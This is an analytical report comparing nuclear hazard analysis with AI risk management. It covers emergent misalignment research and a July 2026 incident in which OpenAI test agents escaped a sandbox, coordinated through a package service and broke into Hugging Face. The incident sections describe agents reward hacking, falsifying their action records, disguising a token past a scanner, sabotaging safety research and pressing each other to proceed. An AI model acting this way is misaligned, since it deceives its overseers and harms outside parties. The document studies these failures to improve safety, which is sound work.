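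In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, object that AI companies now both measure the risks of AI and decide whether to accept them, although the companies have an interest in the answer. The paper starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

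They also think that companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without the substance. A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. It shows that the system meets a target set beforehand. They point out that in Google DeepMind's framework, the safety case helps set the target. A company that sets its own target and judges whether it has met it can pass without its system being safe.

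Another complaint is that the claims are too vague to check. A promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" gives no measure of size or likelihood. Engineers who build industrial protection systems, by contrast, use safety integrity levels, the strictest of which allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Khlaaf and Myers West add that nobody can show a system to be safe in general. Aviation authorities, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no certificate covers every kind of vehicle.

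They write mainly about military AI, and they argue that fear of losing an arms race with China has become an excuse for accepting lower standards. But the point about who sets the limits also applies to civilian systems. Nuclear history supports it, since Japan's regulator had let companies write the justification for ignoring station blackouts.

The AEC was promoting nuclear power when it adopted its dose limits, and one of those limits was fairly arbitrary. This history only partly fits Khlaaf and Myers West's description of American safety thresholds as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation. It matters more that the limits applied to every applicant, and that an applicant who missed one could not simply replace it.

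They also treat the danger of AI systems acting harmfully on their own as largely speculative. That view is much harder to maintain after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test (discussed in a later section). Their objection to self-set thresholds does not depend on this point, and if anything, a real incident makes independent limits more important.

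Developers can reasonably reply that when they wrote their first frameworks, governments had set no thresholds, and that a self-chosen limit was better than none. This was a good argument in 2023, but it weakens the longer the arrangement lasts. The Code addresses part of the criticism, because a public authority can now read the full framework and companies must give suitable outside evaluators access to their models. But companies still choose their own criteria, which is the central criticism.

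Numerical limits from a regulator would help, but only partly. A safety integrity level counts failures per demand, which is well defined for a reactor trip, but a demand on a general-purpose model could be any of a vast range of requests. A regulator could instead limit the expected number of deaths, but checking compliance would require probabilities as uncertain as those in the poisoned-document example. The NRC had the same difficulty with failed shutdown and eventually required specific equipment instead, which an inspector could verify. AI regulators might also do better to start by requiring particular safeguards and tests against a specified attacker.

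### Unsettled questions in the method itself

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) catalogues problems in the field, and some of its authors also worked on these lists. Two contributed to the AI version of PRA, and Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Code.

They cover risk management from planning to mitigation and sort the problems by cause. In some cases scientists disagree on the answer, in some AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and in others people agree on what should happen but do not do it. This division is useful because more research will not help much if companies are ignoring a method that already works, and stricter enforcement will not help if no method exists.

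Under this scheme, the difficulty of measuring what a model cannot do falls mainly under scientific disagreement. The dispute over safety cases is a conflict with established practice. If a company signed the Code and then wrote only a few perfunctory scenarios, that would be poor implementation.

Ziosi and colleagues leave solutions to the companies, regulators and researchers involved. They caution that their catalogue is incomplete. Where they found few problems, people may not yet understand the area well enough to identify more. A list of hazards could be short for the same reason.

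Established safety standards begin with planning, before any search for hazards. An organisation states what the system is for, where it will operate, who is likely to use it and what the safety goals are. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal. A reactor designer can state all of this before listing any accidents. Most of the international standards for managing AI risk assume that an AI developer can too, because they were written for systems with narrow purposes. This is difficult for the developer of a general-purpose model, who sells it partly because customers will find uses that the developer never considered.

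## Training on insecure code that changed a model's behaviour everywhere

Developers often adapt a general-purpose model to a particular job by training it further on examples, which is called fine-tuning. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful or hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions or the interests of the people the model should help. The researchers found the effect by experiment rather than hazard analysis, much as the nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island about an accident missing from its list of design basis accidents.

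### The experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the reply was code containing a security flaw, with no comment or warning. On new tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original model rarely did so.

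The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for agreement with human values. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model's answers included a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband consider hiring a hitman, and a claim that AIs should enslave humans.

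Three control groups helped to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code was not enough. Models trained on the same insecure code did not change either if the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The change therefore seems to depend on the assistant hiding the flaws from a user who trusted it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but their answers to ordinary questions did not show the same hostility. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests.

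The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, at about 50 per cent, and almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the more famous figure comes from the eight questions, which the original researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is still far too high for a product with millions of users.

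### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, the group asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result would be in a long list of possible results that included the real ones. According to a post by the senior author, Owain Evans, quoted by Boing Boing (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mention of Hitler. In a mid-2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called this "a little survey" and said he was not aware of any theory that had predicted the effect. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* likewise states that, as far as its authors know, nobody had predicted it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with other data, and their paper,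 *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, called the survey result evidence of an "alarming gap" in understanding.

Researchers did know about a related hazard. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier studies showing that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. An analyst considering the hazards of this training in 2024 might therefore have listed insecure code and weaker refusals. A test for insecure code would have shown only what the training was meant to produce, and a test for weaker refusals would have shown little wrong.

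Assessors using the AI version of probabilistic risk assessment could easily have missed it too, because they mainly vary one characteristic at a time, and in this experiment changing one characteristic changed many others.

### Other training data

Other groups soon produced the effect with different data. For example, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues trained a model only on unusual aesthetic preferences (*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, 2026).

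| Extra training data | Effect on unrelated questions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Misaligned answers, most often when the question looked like the training data | Betley and colleagues |
| Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports | Up to 40% of answers misaligned | Betley and colleagues, reviewing other work |
| Unusual aesthetic preferences | 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned | Gupta and colleagues |
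| Bird names that fell out of use after the 19th century | Some models answer as if it were still the 19th century, with period views on women | 80,000 Hours |

Evans's group discovered the bird-name effect by accident while investigating something else.

These datasets are somewhat artificial, but Anthropic found a similar effect in conditions much closer to its ordinary training. In the interview, Evans describes how Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks that a program scored. Some of the tasks had loopholes that let the model get a high score without doing the work. Exploiting such loopholes is called reward hacking. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When Anthropic's researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

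Evans also described a case that arose outside any experiment. AI companies keep internal models that answer every request, including dangerous ones, so they can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Some of these models at Anthropic turned out to have malicious tendencies that the company had not intended. Anthropic does not release them, but its staff were using them to develop new models.

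### Does it still happen in 2026?

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. Their score is the share of the remaining room for worsening that the model used up:

score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 60 per cent of its answers before training and 77 per cent afterwards, the rate rose by 17 of a possible 40 percentage points, so its score is 0.425. The average score across behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, though part of that may reflect a general loss of ability. It was 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, the two newest models.

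There are reasons to be cautious about this apparent progress. Gemma 4 scored 0.425 for deception despite its low average. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left an important part of most of its layers untouched, which may be why so little changed. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

There is less evidence on the strongest commercial models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that GPT-4.1 is the largest frontier model the public can fine-tune through OpenAI's service, so outside researchers cannot run the same test on its more powerful successors.

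The effect is also less universal than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. They found a strong link between model size and misalignment, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear link. But when Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models were affected, so the choice of data seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

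### Why a bad habit might spread

The most popular explanation is that the fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. A language model first learns from text by and about every kind of person, and its developers then train it to write as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code gives it thousands of examples of that assistant quietly deceiving a trusting user. The model is more likely to fit these examples by learning that the assistant is malicious in general than by learning that it is kind and honest except when writing Python. Evans thinks the second personality would be very odd and would hardly ever appear in the text the model first learned from.

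This would explain the control groups' results, since an assistant that supplies flawed code on request is not being malicious. It may also help explain why insecure code affected weaker models less, as they may not understand what is wrong with the replies.

Studies of models' internals provide some evidence for the idea. OpenAI's researchers found a feature, or recurring pattern in a model's internal activity, that they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened it, and it then became active on questions unrelated to code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that another group found similar directions in the internal activity of separately fine-tuned models and could use them to suppress the bad behaviour. Early work summarised by Schreiber and Goldstein, so far limited to small models, suggests that developers might also detect the change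 during training by comparing a model's weight updates with such a direction.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures, and found that the effect depended heavily on minor details of the data. A misaligned model seemed to recover almost at once after a handful of good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With that difference removed, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

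### What a safe result can tell you

A safe result for one size of pipe break is usually some evidence about breaks of similar size. Here, a narrow change in how a model wrote code affected what it told people about their marriages. A developer who checked the model's code and its refusals would have had little reason to test its marriage advice, and good results on refusals would have been no evidence that the advice was safe.

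A good result could even depend on the wording or choice of questions. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, every insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had seemed unaffected. Across the eight models Domingues and colleagues tested, the insecure-code data produced an average rate of misaligned answers of zero on the original eight questions, but a wider test detected more discrimination.

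Attempts to fix the problem can make it harder to find. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three common remedies:

- mixing the bad data with plenty of good data
- training on good data afterwards
- telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting

All three reduced misalignment in standard tests, but some remained and reappeared when a question resembled the original bad data. The researchers warn that these triggers can be "difficult to predict or enumerate in advance".

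In the interview, Evans describes a model trained mostly on ordinary recipes, along with fish and seafood recipes that contained an undisclosed poison. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested something like stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one question in 1,000 mentions the sea and the model answers 30 per cent of those badly. A developer who tests it on 1,000 typical questions has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no bad answers. If the public asks ten million questions a day, the model gives about 3,000 bad answers a day. More varied testing would help, and Evans thinks it might at least arouse suspicion. He would prefer to inspect the network directly, but says the methods do not yet work well enough.

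This failure is harder to bound because it is so sensitive to the details of the training data. If the length of the training answers can change the outcome, an analyst has no simple way to decide which untested cases a tested one covers. The same sensitivity may mean that the failure is partly an artefact and will be uncommon in practice, which would be a reason for less alarm.

### Once the failure had a name

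Researchers made rapid progress once they knew what to look for. Within about a year and a half, they had a plausible explanation, several ways to measure the effect and some ways to prevent it.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early could have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, but they had studied the timing in only one mid-sized model, where the effect was weak.

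General misalignment can still be only partly prevented. In models trained on medical advice, stopping training early enough to avoid it always meant losing more than a tenth of the skill. Better initial training did not protect models either. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models that had been initially trained on different mixtures of text, and all four became misaligned, including those that had behaved best beforehand.

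The most impressive evidence for this reply comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Teams of AI agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking. Each team had up to 48 hours to invent training methods for a small model and could see the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

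The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had made proposals. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise theirs. The improvements were also incomplete, and in test runs on sycophancy the full system closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

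All ten failures already had names, definitions and public benchmarks. Even for these known failures, methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that without a benchmark for an unknown failure, their agents would have nothing to improve, and they suggest training a separate system to predict new failures.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Forecasting* that developers currently discover this kind of misalignment only after training, by auditing the finished model. Their system, a first step towards predicting it, reads the training data beforehand and estimates the chance that a given failure will become more common. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, the system ranks them correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Leading AI models asked directly were right between 48 and 65 per cent of the time,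 compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The system is useful but not yet reliable. It was right in about 70 per cent of cases when half the cases were real failures, but failures actually appeared in only about 22 per cent of the test cases. If it misses failures and raises false alarms at the same rate, among 1,000 test cases it would catch about 150 of the 220 failures and raise nearly 240 false alarms.

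It also needs a definition of the failure and sample questions that test for it, so it cannot identify a kind of failure that nobody has described. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because people already knew in early 2025 that models could deceive users or give dangerous advice. They did not know that training on insecure code could cause this behaviour, which a good enough forecaster might have predicted.

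## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: an AI incident set against the lists

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large number of AI agents when hundreds of them broke out of their isolated test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hardly anyone had predicted that training on insecure code would turn a model hostile, but people had predicted behavior like this for years, and OpenAI's precautions still failed to stop it.

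On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026).

### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data called a flag. Each agent worked alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to see what the models could do without them.

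According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

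| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after a security repair |
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up the main message board |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials and shares them |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 | An alarm alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
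| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face incident |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. The alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. Staff made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.

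### Why the agents attacked

The agents got the flags easily. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, including falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained such falsifications, all apparently small trials.

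METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. Either way, this was reward hacking. It was also pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag.

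The difference between the two accounts would matter to someone listing hazards. An analyst who had listed "an agent steals the answers" would have locked up the answers, but these agents already had them.

METR's counts are probably more reliable than its account of motives. Its investigators had six days and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR also could not rule out that the model had deliberately deceived the investigators, because copies of it had taken part in the attack.

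### What OpenAI had listed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warned of the general danger that a model with strong hacking skills, able to act for a long time without human direction, might bypass safeguards such as "sandboxing or monitoring services". It also listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as "research categories", areas where OpenAI was still working out the threats and how to measure them.

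OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists loss of control as one of its four main risks. Its definition of that risk covers a model that evades its developer's controls and a model that acts on its own in a way that would count as theft if a person did it. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox and copies another company's private code fits both descriptions.

So this class of failure was on the list. But a reactor designer who lists a pipe break has to show that the plant can withstand one, and these documents required no similar demonstration for an internal test. The governance framework's procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The model behind most of the attack was internal. The framework also calls its levels for loss of control "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself.

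Another problem is that the levels describe what a model can do, while many copies working together may be able to do more. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A company that tests agents one at a time could therefore assign a model a lower level than the combined abilities of a thousand cooperating copies would warrant.

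No category in either framework describes many copies of a model, each with a different task, pooling their work. The frameworks included the general class of incident but seem to have omitted this particular combination.

### Was it a rare coincidence?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier involving "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names impossible tasks, models that kept going for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments.

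It is fair to call the incident "unexpected", but doubtful that it was "rare", because each contributing factor was known or deliberate. ExploitGym's creators had said some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board.

The ingredients also reinforced each other. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. Multiplying the probabilities of three such events as if they were independent would give far too small a number, as it did for GE's scram system.

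The number of agents matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a message board. If a company launches 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. The others only have to find the board.

A good hazard analysis might well have found this combination. A team working through the sandbox with guide words could have asked what an agent would do if its task had no solution, and what else it could reach through the package service. But the team would also have produced hundreds of other combinations, with no obvious way to tell which one would matter. By early July, however, OpenAI no longer had to rely on hypothetical cases.

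### The warnings

OpenAI's own reports describe several earlier cases, and one that followed the break-in, in which a barrier did not hold:

| Date in 2026 | Barrier that OpenAI relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before July, during internal use | A sandbox meant to block outside access | A model took an hour to find a flaw, then posted its work on a public website |
| Before July, during internal use | A scanner that blocks login tokens | A model disguised a token to get it past the scanner |
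| 26 May | No internet access during some training tasks | Agents reached the internet through the package service |
| 26 June – 4 July | Limited permissions on the package service | Agents became administrators, and their activity eventually crashed the service |
| 19 July | Boundaries inside OpenAI's research network | Agents gained full control of a research cluster |

OpenAI handled the first two cases well. According to its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused the model, turned the observed failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and tried out the changes before restoring limited access. The post concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It is dated 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

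The warnings about the package service had much less effect. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the crash, responders found that agents had taken over the service. The responders rebuilt it, but those leading the response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant. The tests resumed on 7 July.

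This resembles the near miss at Davis-Besse, where engineers understood what had gone wrong but the warning did not reach the operators who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The European Code's near-miss rule would have helped only if somebody had recognised the events of May and June as near misses.

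### The barrier that had to hold

The test depended on the sandbox because OpenAI had removed or left out most of its other protections, often for understandable reasons. It had switched off the hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. The test also lacked the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen and the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial products to stay within bounds. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), were not running on these tests.

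The sandbox had one deliberate opening, the package service, because agents often need to install software. All the agents shared the service, and it could reach the internet. It was rather like the basement switchgear at Fukushima, shared equipment whose failure defeated protections that looked separate in the design.

OpenAI blocked the known flaws on 5 and 6 July, but agents reached the internet again through different ones just after midnight on 8 July. NRC staff had argued in 1978 that correcting one hidden fault in a scram system does little if many others remain. The same problem arose here, but unlike a sticking relay, the agents were also searching for the remaining faults.

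OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents' reasoning was often very explicit. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a new kind.

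### Why many copies are not many safeguards

Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. If copies of a model decided independently, a developer might hope that enough of them would refuse, or that at least one would raise the alarm.

The copies were far from independent. Agents running on the same model share learned values and a training history, so a situation that leads one astray is likely to lead others astray too. They had also influenced each other. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the board, which it took as permission. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

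Refusals by some agents would not have been enough, because a single agent that does not refuse can do the damage. A redundant pump makes a reactor safer because one working pump can cool the core, but each extra copy of an agent adds another chance of failure.

Even agents running on different models were not fully separate. On 19 July, agents on another internal model found material that the earlier agents had left on the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Monitors can also lack separation if a company builds them from the model they are supposed to watch.

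OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. In some cases the training had rewarded the cheating. The failure rate of this "component" was therefore rising during training, and a measurement from the start of the run would have been out of date by the end.

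### What can be counted once a failure has a name

METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. People can count a kind of failure once they have defined it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw agents take unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

The failure occurred in about 8 per cent of the 122 runs. With so few runs, the true rate is uncertain, and the 95 per cent Wilson interval is about 4.5 to 14 per cent. In 1,000 similar runs, AISI could expect between about 45 and 140 such cases. This is a much better basis for a risk estimate than the guesses in the poisoned-document example, but 122 runs were enough only because the failure was common.

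The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If agents in different runs can communicate, one agent's discovery can spread to the rest, and a hundred bad runs may have a single cause. It is unclear whether the July incident should count as 700 failures or one. An estimate made before the message board existed would also have been far too low for an agent that joined the board afterwards.

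The count applies only to the failure that AISI defined. It does not measure how often agents do something harmful that nobody thought to look for.

#### Why test results do not give the rate in ordinary use

An ordinary user cannot use AISI's figure or the events at OpenAI to estimate how likely an agent is to misbehave. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that customers get.

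Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 per cent of unprotected test runs go wrong and that the protections cut this to 0.05 per cent. If customers ran a million equally difficult tasks a day, 500 of them would still go wrong. The real figure would probably be much lower, because most customers do not ask for anything like an impossible hacking task, and OpenAI gave some of the test agents far more reasoning time than its products allow. But customers also create situations that no test includes, and some failures, like those caused by insecure code, may depend on details that testers would not think to vary.

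The factor of 100 is uncertain, because OpenAI measured it on the kind of task that had already gone wrong and says only that the rate *can* fall that far. The unprotected result is more useful for judging what might happen if the other protections failed, which is the case an engineer would assume in a nuclear analysis.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model and the models derived from it. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to the incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's largest planned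 reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra-class models, the rule covers every use of tools. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is the right default. Thirty minutes is slow compared with a reactor scram, but it would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first Hugging Face server to administrator-level control. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically.

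OpenAI's new security design comes closest to nuclear practice. The company now assumes that any single sandbox, service or computer may be compromised, including through an unknown flaw, and wants separate layers of protection to contain the damage. Like the NRC's policy on software, this approach does not require a list of causes. Its value depends on whether the layers are independent, and OpenAI plans to have its own models test them. Those models may miss the same flaws in every layer, or, given the July break-in, may not be entirely trustworthy as testers.

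Outsiders have not checked whether these measures address the cause. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder reported that shortly before the agreement, METR had called for independent investigations that also covered root causes, while acknowledging that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR had to rely on an invitation and could not demand this kind of information, as the NRC could from a plant's owner.

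OpenAI has also asked for outside rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs supports compulsory national safety requirements based on what a model can do.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before large training runs. This is a significant change, because *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument for deploying a system. The incident is a good reason for the change, since the first message board appeared during a training run in May. The model that did most of the damage was never going to be deployed, so nobody would have written a safety case for its release.

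Such a case would be harder to write than one for a new reactor, because nobody can describe in detail before a training run how the finished model will behave. A reactor's designer also has to convince the regulator before the plant runs, but can submit drawings of it. An AI developer could still state what the model will be able to access during training, which monitors will watch it, what would make staff stop the run, and what would contain the model if it turned out much more capable than expected. An outside engineer could check most of those claims without knowing how the model will behave.

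## What makes a set of failures boundable, and whether AI qualifies

People can stay safe even when a list of failures omits something, and including the right failure doesn't guarantee that anyone is protected from it. The nuclear and AI cases compared below include examples of both.

| Case | On the list | How analysts looked for the worst case | Outside the list | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
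| Large pipe break | Breaks of every size up to the largest pipe | Calculated many sizes, places and equipment failures | Cladding weakened by hydrogen, and fuel escaping from burst rods | More research and a proposed new rule |
| Failed shutdown | Disturbances in which the control rods work | Assumed the worst single failure | A shared fault that keeps the rods out | Separate shutdown and cooling equipment |
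| Three Mile Island | A relief valve that opens by accident | Assumed the worst single equipment failure | Operators turning down working pumps | A search for near misses, and risk studies of individual plants |
| Fukushima Daiichi | A tsunami of about 6 metres | Used historical earthquakes | A wave of 14–15 metres | Portable pumps and generators at US plants |
| Protection software | Complete or partial failure, whatever the cause | Combined the failure with every listed accident | Unwanted actions during an accident | Backups of a different kind |
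| Training on insecure code | Insecure code and weaker refusals, at most | Had no established method | Hostile answers on unrelated subjects | New tests and partial remedies |
| Hugging Face break-in | Loss of control, in general terms | Measured what single models could do | Hundreds of agents pooling their work | Compulsory monitoring and layered containment |

The pipe break comes closest to a bounded failure envelope. Analysts missed two effects even there, but the plants' margins probably cover them. Comparing it with the other cases suggests six conditions that let a list bound failures:

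- The source of harm has a known limit, as decay heat does.
- Known laws hold between the tested points, so a few calculations can stand for the cases in between.
- The system has a defined function and setting, so an analyst can tell what counts as a failure.
- Usable data exist on how often things fail, at least for the parts.
- Independent barriers stand between a failure and the public.
- The system has a safe state, and something other than the failed part can bring it there.

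A system does not have to meet all six conditions. Engineers have no good failure rates for protection software, and no law lets them extend a test result from one input to another. Regulators license it anyway because its function is clear, a different system can do the same job, and the plant has a safe state. At Fukushima, by contrast, engineers knew how much heat the fuel could produce, but one flood disabled several barriers at once. Good barriers can make up for poor data, but a longer list of failures did not make up for barriers that shared a weakness in any of these cases.

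### AI against the six conditions

A general-purpose model has no counterpart to the fixed stock of radioactive material in a reactor core. The harm it could do depends partly on its abilities, which tests can easily underestimate, and partly on what people connect it to. A limit is more likely to come from the connections, because a company can count a system's accounts and network links and remove some of them.

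No known law relates a model's behaviour on one prompt to its behaviour on a similar one. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved on subjects far from the training data, and the effect depended on details that few people would have thought important. Research on models' internal patterns may eventually supply such laws, but the results so far conflict.

A model usually has no defined function or setting, though a product built on it can have both. Safety researchers disagree mostly about this condition.

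AI companies have plenty of operating experience. A model that handles ten million requests in a day has met about 90 times as many demands as the Electric Power Research Institute found in the whole record of reactor scrams. But much of that experience loses its value when the company replaces the model. A failure may also go uncounted because it looks like an ordinary answer.

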